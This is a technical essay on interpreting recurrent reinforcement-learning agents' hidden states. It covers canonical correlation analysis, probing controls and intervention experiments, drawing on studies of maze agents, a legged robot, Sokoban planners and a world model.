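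Other proposals measure the probe's effort directly. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for reporting accuracy together with the probe's complexity, because either measure alone is easy to game. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, and reports that this measure doesn't need the tuning that selectivity does.

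*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control tasks that also suit rollouts well. It probes hidden states from a language model's chain of reasoning, where a state's position in the chain partly predicts its label. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. In rollouts, time step replaces position, so the second control swaps targets between episodes at the same time step.

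*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But later layers may not use that property.

### A stored variable that nothing reads

Suppose the starting square of the T-maze has a lamp that is red or green at random and has nothing to do with the goal. We divide the hidden state into a part $m_t$, which does all the work, and one extra unit $d_t$, which stores the lamp's colour as +1 or −1 until the end of the episode:

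$$m_t = F(m_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad d_t = f(d_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The actor and critic receive only $m_t$, and $d_t$ has no influence on later values of $m$. CCA between the hidden state and the lamp's colour gives a correlation of 1.0. The correlation holds in new episodes, disappears when we swap colours between episodes, and remains after we regress out the current input in the corridor, where the lamp is out of sight. But if we set $d_t$ to zero on every step, every action and value estimate stays the same.

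In this network, the unit's outgoing weights are all zero, so we can tell from the weights that the unit isn't used. The weights don't always make this clear. In a linear recurrent layer, we can rotate the hidden state and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing the agent's behaviour or the canonical correlations. Every unit may then carry some information about the lamp's colour and have nonzero outgoing weights, even though the colour still affects nothing.

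A similar problem occurs when the agent stores a copy of a useful variable but never uses the copy. Suppose $m_t$ contains one unit that stores the goal's side, and we add another that stores the same thing but has no outgoing connections. Both units have a loading of 1, and ridge CCA gives them equal weights. But only deleting the original affects the agent's behavior, by making it guess at the junction.

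As long as a unit's outgoing weights are zero, no training signal reaches its incoming weights, so they keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. How much such a unit stores therefore depends on how much memory random weights provide.

### Memory in random weights

White, Lee and Sompolinsky, in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, calculated this for a linear recurrent network of $N$ units:

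$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + v s_t + \text{noise}.$$

The inputs $s_t$ are independent random numbers with variance 1, and $v$ is a fixed vector of length 1. Training changes neither $W$ nor $v$. For each lag, a separate linear readout tries to recover the input from $k$ steps ago. The covariance between the hidden state and that input is $p_k = W^k v$, so the one-target formula for CCA gives the squared canonical correlation

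$$m(k) = p_k^\top C_{HH}^{-1}\, p_k.$$

Without noise, these values sum to exactly $N$ over all lags for any stable $W$ that makes $C_{HH}$ invertible. A random network of 128 units therefore has linear memory equivalent to 128 perfectly recalled inputs.

Noise reduces this total. White and colleagues derived an approximation for the case where $W$ is a random rotation that also shrinks the activity slightly:

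$$m(k) \approx \frac{\alpha^k q}{1+\alpha^k q},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the activity's squared length that survives each step, and $q$ depends on $\alpha$, the noise and the number of units. Take 128 units, $\alpha = 0.9$, and noise that adds about 1% as much variance per step as the input does. Then $q$ is about 530, and the canonical correlation is 0.98 for the input from 30 steps ago, 0.86 for 50 steps and 0.12 for 100. The input from 50 steps ago accounts for only 0.05% of the variance in the activity, but whitening removes that handicap.

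Not all random weights work this well. When White and colleagues drew the entries of $W$ independently from a Gaussian distribution, usable memory did not grow in proportion to the number of units. Echo state networks rely on this kind of memory. *Distributed Sequence Memory of Multidimensional Inputs in Recurrent Networks* (2016) explains that their recurrent weights are random and stay untrained. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) cites a proof that their linear memory for independent inputs also can't exceed $N$. An LSTM's gates change its memory capacity, so the best control is an untrained copy of the agent being studied, as in the belief study by Hennig and colleagues.

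An untrained control shows whether the variable can be decoded without training. It can't show whether the trained agent uses the variable, because trained output layers can use memory that random recurrent weights provide. Wang and colleagues' agents, for example, solved memory tasks with trained output layers and untrained recurrent layers.

### Information that the task does not need

Trained networks also contain information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks, including bidirectional LSTMs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe on the final LSTM state still distinguished past from present in other sentences 78.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The score was 80.4% for a network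 trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random initial vectors, the two scores fell to 62.9% and 63.9%.

The researchers then removed language from the experiment. An LSTM had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and they inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. A probe detected the *c* well above chance, although the task did not depend on that letter. Networks with fewer hidden units solved the task about equally well but retained less information about the *c*.

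We could run the same kind of experiment on agents by training a second agent in an environment where the variable doesn't affect reward. If the variable correlates equally well with both agents' hidden states, the correlation isn't evidence that the first agent needs it. Agents won't necessarily keep irrelevant information, though, since Lambrechts and colleagues found that their GRU agents lost information about irrelevant variables during training.

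Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much a network's hidden layer can vary while its function stays the same. They began with two-layer linear networks, which compute $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the weights $W_2Q^{-1}$ and $QW_1$ produce the same output from different hidden activity. The choice of $Q$ doesn't change the correlations that CCA finds.

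But a network can also pass irrelevant inputs to its hidden layer and cancel them at the output, which does affect CCA. The earlier two-unit example works this way if we treat its units as a hidden layer. Unit 1 carries $v+n$, unit 2 carries $n$, and the output is their difference, $v$. The hidden layer has a canonical correlation of 1 with both $v$ and $n$, though the output doesn't depend on $n$. Deleting unit 2 would still change the output, from $v$ to $v+n$.

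The hidden activity of a nonlinear network can also change without changing the network's predictions. Braun and colleagues gave a classifier of handwritten digits extra units that, like the lamp unit, had arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones. They also altered the classifier's weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

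In the linear networks, good generalisation and robustness to noisy inputs did not force the hidden layer to reflect the task, but robustness to noise in the weights did. If recurrent agents behave similarly, an agent's success in new mazes is no reason to think that its hidden state contains only what it needs. Training methods that keep weights small may make such a hidden state more likely.

If two linear networks both preserve all their inputs in the hidden layer, every canonical correlation between the two layers is 1, even when the networks compute different functions. This follows from the algebra. Braun and colleagues tested linear regression and another similarity measure, not CCA.

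### Variance and importance

A feature that accounts for more of a network's activity does not necessarily matter more to its output, though researchers often assume it does. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this assumption in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained feedforward networks with 32 binary inputs to report two features, each through its own linear output from the last hidden layer. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

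Learning order explains part of the gap, which narrowed when the networks learned the hard feature first. The bias also depends on the architecture. In ResNets, a type of image network, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although shape was harder to learn. None of the networks was recurrent.

Plain CCA should find both features in such a layer, because whitening removes the difference in variance. Running PCA first can bring the bias back. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components, the network's accuracy was perfect on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Before running CCA on a reduced hidden state, we should therefore feed that state through the agent's output layers and check that the agent's behaviour is preserved.

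Lampinen and colleagues point out that ignoring variance would introduce another large bias, because many components of the activity are noise. The outputs of their two-feature network depend on only two dimensions of the last hidden layer, but CCA can give a variable stored in any other dimension the same perfect score as one stored in those two.

An untrained control has limits, because a trained network may use a feature that was already easy to decode before training. A linear probe could decode the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, yet adding or subtracting the feature's activity pattern in the trained network flipped the network's answer on every test item.

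### Acting on a correlate

Even if the agent relies on the information in some direction, the variable in $Y$ may not be the one it computes with. For example, in a 50-step corridor whose junction looks like every other square, an agent has to work out when to turn. One agent might count its steps, while another tracks its position by sensing its own movement. In error-free episodes, both hidden states correlate perfectly with position, and deleting the relevant direction makes both agents fail.

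If we push each agent back five squares on its way to the junction, the agent that counts steps turns five squares too early, while the other still turns at the junction. In ordinary rollouts, where nothing pushes the agents, step count tracks position, so the hidden state can have a canonical correlation with position even if the policy doesn't use position.

For value, we also have to specify which part of the agent uses it, since a critic's estimate may be used only for training, as in the networks of Song et al.

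### Variables that CCA misses

The opposite error occurs when the policy uses a variable that has a low canonical correlation with the hidden state. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found an example in trained networks. Their GRUs had to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks with 48 and 64 units repeated the whole sequence correctly 95% and 97% of the time.

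Replacing individual symbols in memory by editing a separate linear subspace for each position almost never worked in these small networks. The update gates close gradually as the sequence proceeds, so the networks store symbols at different scales. Edits that accounted for scale succeeded 83% and 87% of the time. Networks with 512 or 1,024 units used separate linear subspaces. At 128 units, the size of the dot-motion agent's LSTM, linear edits worked for 1% of single symbols and 54% of neighbouring pairs.

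These were tests of interventions, but a small example shows what such a code does to CCA. Let one unit hold

$$h = s_1 + 0.1\,s_2 + 0.01\,s_3,$$

where each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. The unit's correlations with the three variables are 0.995, 0.10 and 0.01. A nonlinear layer can nevertheless recover all three by taking the sign of $h$ to get $s_1$, subtracting $s_1$, and repeating the procedure on the remainder. If $Y$ contains all three variables, CCA finds a single pair with a correlation of 1, which suggests that the unit holds one mixture and not three separate values.

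Small networks in the string task retained less irrelevant information, so a variable that can be decoded from a small network is more likely to be relevant. But small networks may also be more likely to pack variables into codes that linear methods can't separate, so failing to decode a variable may be weaker evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

A variable can also be encoded in the timing of activity. Suppose the activities of two units are the cosine and sine of an angle that completes a rotation every four steps when the coming reward is small and every five when it is large. If the starting angle is random, the activity of these two units on any single step contains no information about the reward. The reward can be decoded from two consecutive steps, because the angle changes by 90 degrees per step when the reward is small and 72 when it is large.

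A recurrent agent can't store such a variable only in its timing, because its next state depends only on its current state and input. Something else in the hidden or cell state must set the speed of rotation. It may be encoded nonlinearly or only in the cell state, so a low correlation with the hidden state wouldn't rule it out.

We can look for nonlinear codes by expanding $Y$, for example by giving each square of the T-maze its own column. Lampinen and colleagues gave a column to each possible pattern of the hard feature's inputs. This finds intermediate steps of a calculation as well as its result, but it requires knowing which inputs matter. Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system could therefore use variables that no simple decoder would find, and no expansion of $Y$ would be practical. Homomorphic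 encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and there is no evidence here that trained agents do anything like it.

### What decoding is good for

One set of rollouts is enough to test whether dozens of variables can be decoded, and each regression or CCA usually takes seconds, whereas intervention experiments need new runs for every change. Decodability may be enough for a monitor that reports an agent's position, whether or not the policy uses the same information.

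Canonical correlation analysis can also rule out strong claims. If a variable has a canonical correlation of 0 with the hidden state, it is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the hidden units, including the logits of a linear actor and the estimate of a linear critic. With enough data, this result refutes the claim that the value estimate rises and falls linearly with the variable. If the output layers are nonlinear, ruling out a dependence also requires that a nonlinear probe fail to decode the variable. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one.

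Decoding also narrows the search for where to intervene. In a layer of 128 units, a random direction has on average 1/128 of its squared length along any given direction. Lampinen and colleagues used simple regressions of the activity on each feature to find activation patterns in Haufe's sense, then edited the activity along those patterns. Moving the activity along one feature's pattern could flip every answer about that feature without changing any answer about the other. They treat activity as representing a variable when the variable can be reliably decoded from it and changing the activity alters behaviour in the expected way. They also warn that researchers usually intervene on directions they have already found by decoding, so variables that the decoder missed remain untested.

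## Testing canonical directions by intervention

To find out whether an agent uses a canonical direction, we can change its hidden activity along that direction and see what it does next. Let the columns of $W$ be $K$ canonical directions and $\mu$ the average hidden state. At step $t$ of a rollout we compute the coordinates

$$z_t = W^\top (h_t - \mu),$$

replace them with new values $z_t'$, convert these back into a hidden state $h_t'$, and let the agent continue from there. A second run with the same environment, the same random numbers and no edit gives the comparison.

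There are three common ways to choose the new values. Deleting a coordinate sets it to 0, which is its average. Randomising replaces it with a value from another episode. Setting gives it a chosen value, for example its usual value when the goal is to the south.

### Mapping the edit back to the units

With 128 units and ten directions, infinitely many hidden states share the same ten coordinates, so the coordinates alone don't determine how the units should change. We therefore keep the original state and add only a change:

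$$h_t' = h_t + P\,(z_t' - z_t), \qquad W^\top P = I.$$

The condition on $P$ ensures that the edited state really has the new coordinates. Two choices of $P$ satisfy it:

$$P_{\text{pinv}} = W(W^\top W)^{-1}, \qquad P_{\text{pattern}} = C_{HH}W.$$

The first uses the pseudo-inverse of $W^\top$, which changes the units as little as possible. The second uses the activation patterns, which change each unit in proportion to how much it normally varies with the coordinate.

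Suppose we want to delete $v$ in the earlier two-unit example, where unit 1 carries $v+n$, unit 2 carries $n$, and the canonical direction $(1,-1)$ recovers $v$.

| Edit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Coordinate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $v+n$ | $n$ | $v$ |
| Subtract the weights times the coordinate | $n$ | $n+v$ | $-v$ |
| Pseudo-inverse | $n+v/2$ | $n+v/2$ | 0 |
| Activation pattern | $n$ | $n$ | 0 |

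Using the weights as the pattern reverses the variable instead of deleting it. The pseudo-inverse sets the coordinate to 0 but leaves half of $v$ in unit 1 and puts the other half into unit 2, which had none before, so a new probe would still find $v$ with a correlation of 0.45. Only the activation pattern removes $v$, and Belrose and colleagues published this edit in 2023 as LEACE, a method for erasing linearly encoded information from neural networks. If $W$ contains as many independent canonical directions as there are units, the pseudo-inverse and the activation pattern give the same $P$.

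The pattern has a drawback, though. It also moves everything that usually varies with the coordinate. If the critic has a linear output layer with weights $v_c$, a pattern edit of size $\Delta z$ changes the value estimate by

$$v_c^\top C_{HH}\,w\,\Delta z = \mathrm{Cov}(\hat V, z)\,\Delta z.$$

The immediate effect on a linear output, including the logits of a linear actor, therefore follows from the covariance in the original rollouts, so observing it adds no evidence. An edit is informative when its effects depend on later steps or on nonlinear layers.

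For an LSTM, we must also decide which vector to edit. Suppose one cell stores the cue as $c_t = 1$ and its output gate is open, so $h_t = 0.76$. Setting $h_t$ to 0 can change the current action, but the hidden state returns to 0.76 at the next step because the cell state still holds the cue. To make an edit last, we have to change $c_t$ and then recompute $h_t$ from it.

### Hidden states that the agent never visits

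An edited hidden state may never occur in normal operation. In the T-maze, a memory cell holds the cue as +1 or −1, and deleting the coordinate sets it to 0. The agent never had to act on a 0 during training, so its behaviour there may reveal little about how it uses the cue. A similar problem arises when two units hold the cosine and sine of a position on a ring. Setting both to their averages puts the state at the centre of the ring, which corresponds to no position.

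Drawing replacement values from other episodes avoids some of these problems. For example, a randomised cue is then always +1 or −1. Coordinates that belong together, like the cosine and sine, should come from the same recorded step, since mixing steps can also produce a point off the ring. It helps to check whether the whole edited state is about as close to recorded states as they are to each other.

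We can't count on the network to return to normal from an unusual state. Li and colleagues started a trained GRU agent from 100,000 random hidden states and repeated the same recorded observations for about 1,000 steps. Many runs settled into stable cycles, but most of these cycles produced actions that did not match the recorded ones. In a real maze, those actions would have led to different observations. An edit can therefore leave an agent in a stable but unfamiliar pattern. If the agent then fails, the cause may be that pattern rather than the loss of the variable.

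A network can also erase an edit before it has any effect. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, measured how small disturbances grow or shrink in a GRU maze agent. In the trained network, disturbances most commonly shrank by about 0.4% per step, which leaves half of an edit after about 170 steps. In an untrained network, they typically grew by about 2.8% per step, doubling every 25 steps. So the same edit can have a much larger effect in an untrained network simply because that network amplifies disturbances.

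We can repeat the edit at every step to stop the network from erasing it, but this also prevents legitimate updates. For example, if we hold the position coordinate at "square 20" while the agent walks on, the coordinate will conflict with the network's other activity. A single edit is usually easier to interpret, if it lasts long enough.

### Matching the controls to the edit

If deleting ten canonical directions harms an agent, deleting any ten directions might have done the same. The test therefore needs a comparison with random directions, matched on the variance they account for as well as their number. In a layer of 128 units, ten random directions account for about 8% of the variance on average. If the ten canonical directions account for 40%, deleting them removes much more of the variance, so we would expect greater harm whatever the directions encode.

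To match the variance as well, we can draw control directions from the leading principal components and keep only sets that remove about as much variance as the canonical set and have low correlations with the task variable. There may be no such set if the canonical directions take up most of the leading components. We can then add disturbances of equal size along canonical and control directions instead of deleting any directions. Repeating the experiment with 99 control sets shows how unusual the canonical result is.

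Another control is to delete a different variable that is equally easy to decode. In the T-maze with an irrelevant lamp, for example, deleting the lamp's colour should not affect the turn at the junction. Any procedure that rebuilds the whole hidden state from its coordinates also needs a run with the coordinates unchanged, to show whether the rebuilding alone affects behaviour.

### Implanting a remembered route

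Li and Liu applied CCA and intervention to the same recurrent agent. The agent moved through 10 by 10 mazes and saw only the 3 by 3 squares around it. Its memory was a GRU layer, usually with 128 units, and a linear layer turned the hidden state into probabilities for four moves. Each time the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start with its memory intact, so it could find a shorter route on the next attempt. Li and Liu trained it with an evolutionary method that repeatedly mutated the network's weights and favoured versions with short final routes. The trained agent reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes.

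They turned each route into a 21-by-21-pixel image that was brightest along the route, and ran CCA between hidden states and these 441 pixels. The first ten canonical correlations all exceeded 0.8, which is well above chance. CCA between 128 columns of noise and 441 more would give a first correlation of about 0.5 with 4,000 independent samples, the example size in their description of the method.

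Their random baseline is harder to interpret. In the main text, the correlations for random networks are 0.1 to 0.2, which is lower than noise should produce when the fit uses all the columns. But the figure's description reports strong correlations in the first few pairs, followed by a rapid drop. The paper is also inconsistent about whether PCA was applied before CCA. PCA could explain the low values if it removed most of the columns.

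According to the introduction, perturbing the canonical directions doubled path length and halved success. The results section gives no figures for either measure. It reports how many steps the agent needed to settle on a successful route when different hidden states were implanted at the start.

Li and colleagues describe the procedure more fully in their 2026 follow-up. That paper covers simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, but applies this intervention only to the GRU maze agent. They took a hidden state from an agent that had settled on the best route and converted it into canonical coordinates. They then replaced either the top $K$ coordinates or all the others with random noise, mapped the result back to a hidden state with a pseudo-inverse, and started a new episode from it. The convergence times peaked at about the following values.

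| Hidden state at the start | Steps to converge |
|---|---|
| All zeros, the ordinary start | 250 |
| Adapted state, complete | 50 |
| Adapted state, only the top coordinates kept | 50 |
| Adapted state, top coordinates randomised | 250 |

The two papers report the same peaks for the same kind of agent and share a lead researcher, so they should probably count as one result rather than as an independent replication.

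The last two rows are the most informative because they show that the top canonical coordinates were enough to give the agent its head start, while the remaining coordinates could not provide it on their own. This is much better evidence than the correlations that the agent uses the information. Li and Liu also report that implanting random or weakly correlated directions brought almost no benefit.

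But with the top coordinates randomised, the agent did about as well as an agent with no memory of the maze. The experiment therefore shows that the agent lost the advantage of remembering the maze, but the histograms don't support the claim that perturbing the directions makes an agent navigate worse than usual.

Unlike the zero-memory baseline, the implanted state contains the route and is also typical of an adapted agent, which might by itself help the agent settle. Implanting an adapted state from a different maze would separate these two explanations. If only the matching state produces the head start, the agent must be using information about this particular maze.

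The follow-up does not report the number $K$ or the size of the noise, and both matter for the comparison. Randomising 60 of 128 coordinates is a much less precise intervention than randomising 5, and strong noise can put the agent in a state that it has to recover from before it can explore. A control using $K$ random directions with the same variance would have shown how specific the effect is to the top coordinates.

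Li and colleagues randomised the other coordinates only at the start of an episode, which is not enough to support their conclusion that these coordinates are causally irrelevant to the task. They fitted CCA to averages over whole cycles, so the top directions distinguish routes but not necessarily the steps along a route. Activity that tracks the agent's progress could lie in the other coordinates. The first few observations might restore this activity after the randomisation, and the agent might still need it later.

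The route image also combines several variables. It reflects the start, the goal, the route's length and every turn, and the route largely determines the sequence of moves. The agent evidently uses some of this information, but the experiment can't show whether it stores a map, a direction to the goal or a list of moves. Supporting Li and Liu's claim that the canonical directions encode direction and distance would require edits that change one of these variables and leave the others alone.

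### Damage in a walking robot

In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) intervened on individual LSTM units in a simulated four-legged robot they had trained. Its actor and critic each had their own layer of 128 LSTM cells. The actor received 176 signals about the body, the commanded speed and the ground, and controlled 12 motors. While the robot walked normally at the commanded 2 metres per second, the researchers pushed it sideways for 80 milliseconds with a force of 3.5 times its body weight. The best-trained robot recovered in nearly every trial when pushed at the chosen moment in its stride.

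They ablated a unit by holding its activity at its average over a normal stride. Activity during walking follows a closed loop, so ablating every recurrent unit puts the state near the centre of the loop, where it would not normally be during walking. The robot could still walk in this condition, although it slowed to 1.6 metres per second, so the current sensor signals passing forward through the network were enough for walking.

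Recovery from the push depended more on memory. The researchers ablated randomly chosen units, adding eight at a time until all 128 were fixed, in 400 parallel trials. They then compared how often the robot recovered when each cell-state unit was among those ablated, and seven units stood out. Ablating only these seven reduced recovery from 100% to 3%. Other ablations of cell units reduced it that far only when they included nearly the whole layer.

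This comparison controls for the number of units but not their variance. Fixing seven units with unusually large activity might do more damage whatever they encode. It would also be useful to see how the robot walks without a push when only these seven are fixed. The robot could still walk with the entire layer ablated, but fixing a few units while the rest continue to change could disrupt walking in a different way.

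Rush and colleagues found other units with a second method. They scored each unit in the hidden state by multiplying its activity by the effect that a small change in it would have on the motor command for the right hind hip, which swings the leg outwards during recovery. Ablating the four units whose scores changed most after a push reduced recovery to 42%. In the cell state, the same method picked out only two of the seven units that mattered most. Because it looks for units that drive one chosen movement, it can miss units that support recovery in another way.

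The effect of an edit also depended on its timing. A disturbance along the first principal component caused a lasting shift in the rhythm of the gait at moments when it pushed the activity forwards or backwards along its loop, but had little lasting effect when it pushed the activity sideways off the loop. Testing a direction at a single moment is therefore not enough to conclude that it has no effect.

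The ablations show that recovery depends on the seven units, but not what the units represent. They might carry the robot's sideways speed, its place in the stride, or a signal that keeps other units within their working range. Losing any of these could make the robot fall.

### From damage to steering

Changing a variable to a specific wrong value gives a sharper test than removing it. In the same study, Rush and colleagues fixed the robot's forward-speed reading at zero while it was walking, and the robot sped up, as we expect from a controller that compares measured speed with commanded speed. Random interference with a sensor could make a robot stumble, but we have no particular reason to expect it to make the robot faster.

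We can do the same with a canonical direction, for example by editing the stored cue halfway down the T-maze corridor. If we randomise the cue, the agent should turn the correct way in half of the episodes, but the same would happen if the edit disrupted other activity that the agent needs to keep the cue. If we instead set the coordinate to its value for the opposite side, an agent that uses the cue should walk normally to the junction and then turn the wrong way every time. General damage would make it turn correctly only about half the time or stop it from reaching the junction.

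Raising the value estimate may have no effect on the actor, so the value direction needs a separate prediction. The perceptual task of Song et al. is a suitable test because the network can choose a sure reward instead of reporting whether the left or right signal was stronger. If the network uses an internal estimate of expected reward, raising the coordinate for that estimate should make it choose the sure reward less often, without making it favour left over right.

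We could also try to steer the maze agents. In a maze with two equally short routes, we could save an adapted hidden state for each route and swap only their top canonical coordinates. If these coordinates encode the route, the agent should take the route whose coordinates it received.

Bush and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent played Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back. Its convolutional LSTM layers store memory in a grid that matches the board, so Bush and colleagues could probe the activity for each square. They used linear classifiers rather than CCA.

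For each square, the researchers probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both concepts also had a "never" category. Together, the probe outputs across the board give a picture of the agent's intended route and the paths the boxes will take. Unlike a single future action, this picture can be compared with the layout of walls, boxes and targets.

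The decoded plans also became more accurate with further computation when the agent had to stand still at the beginning of a level, although the board had not changed. The agent appeared to extend candidate paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to abandon paths that did not work. A record of moves the agent had already decided on would not need to develop in this way.

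To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the probes' vectors to the cell state at selected squares to discourage the short route and encourage the longer one. The agent often took the longer route, which it would not normally choose. Doing so required a coherent series of moves, which general damage to the network would not easily explain. The result supports the claim that the agent uses the encoded plan, although adding a probe's weight vector may also change other information stored in the same units.

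### Producing the intended future

Steering can still be superficial if an edit changes the next output but the effect then fades or changes into a different one. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) therefore required an edit to produce the intended trajectory over many later steps. The study used a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will develop, rather than an agent that chooses actions. The model's recurrent state had 192 dimensions and combined GRU memories for two moving discs with a memory for the whole scene.

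The researchers wanted to change the velocity of one disc at a given moment by editing only the recurrent state. They ran the model on the same history twice, once with the original velocity at the last step and once with the altered velocity, and subtracted the resulting states. From 1,024 such differences, they extracted the main directions with a singular value decomposition. They then fitted a regression to predict how far to move the state along each direction, given the current scene and the desired change in velocity. To test the method, they edited the state once and had the model predict the next 12 steps without further observations or corrections.

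This method is less affected than CCA by correlations between variables in ordinary trajectories, because it derives directions from the effect of changing one physical variable while the earlier history stays the same. For an agent in a simulator, we could likewise change only the cue on the starting square and compare the two hidden states.

Liu and Chen also checked that the model could predict the altered trajectory when it received the altered observation in the normal way. Without this check, a failed edit might only mean that the model can't predict such trajectories.

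Edits along one or two directions failed their criteria, but edits along four met them. The procedure was then applied unchanged to three newly trained models. Each model had to meet the criteria in at least 80% of cases in two kinds of scene, those without later collisions and those with a collision where the change affected the trajectory.

| New model | Without collisions | With collisions |
|---|---|---|
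| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three models passed, which met the success threshold the researchers had set in advance. Random edits of the same size failed in all three, and edits meant for the other disc or for another time did not produce the intended result either. The same four directions also worked for changes to both components of a disc's velocity, although the regression was fitted only to changes in one component at a time. In the models whose training had also been limited to one-component changes, a median of 90% of these edits met the criteria, compared with 97% when the model received the altered velocity directly.

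Without these controls, the edits to position would have looked like a complete success. The intended edit passed the basic trajectory test in all three development models, but so did a random edit of the same size and no edit at all. The basic test was evidently too lenient to detect such small shifts. None of the models passed the stricter test of whether the effect was specific to the intended disc.

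The setting was favourable in some respects. Half of the training trajectories for the main models contained sudden velocity changes of the kind being tested, so the edited states were probably close to states the models had encountered in training. The models also received no new observations after the edit. An agent receives one at every step, and these may contradict the edit. If we change the agent's position estimate without moving the agent, the next landmark it sees may correct the estimate. The edit may still have worked even if it disappears at that point, and the time it takes to disappear shows how heavily the agent weights new observations.

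### How the network updates the variable

A successful edit shows that changing part of the hidden state has the intended effect, but it may not show how the network keeps the variable up to date. Liu and Chen could insert a new velocity by editing four directions, but the network did not keep the velocity there. They fitted a linear model to the way the recurrent state changed from one step to the next. Only 1.6% to 2.8% of the effect that started in the four directions was still in them after one step. If the effect had spread evenly across all 192 dimensions, about 2.1% would have been in those four.

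In an agent, we can trace the spread of a small edit with derivatives. For an edit along pattern $p_j$ at step $t$, the effect on canonical coordinate $i$ at the next step is approximately

$$\Delta z_i(t+1) \approx w_i^\top\, \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\, p_j\;\Delta z_j(t).$$

For an LSTM, $h$ must include both the hidden state and the cell state. If $i=j$ and the factor in front of $\Delta z_j(t)$ is close to 1, the coordinate keeps its value. If the factor is close to 0, the information has either disappeared or moved elsewhere, and tracking it requires directions outside the canonical set. Derivatives with respect to the input show which observations change the coordinate.

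We can then compare the update with how the variable should change. A position estimate should advance by one square when the agent moves east, but not when it bumps into a wall. The same rule should hold after we set the estimate to another square. A stored cue should stay the same whether the agent moves or bumps into a wall.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues went further and examined the weights that build the plan in a Sokoban agent. The agent is a convolutional recurrent network of the same type as the one Bush and colleagues studied. They found that particular channels of its hidden state store future moves, with one direction per channel. High activity at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square in the channel's direction.

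The convolutional weights between these channels shift activity to neighbouring squares according to each move's effect, extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and cancels its last few steps, so an alternative path can form.
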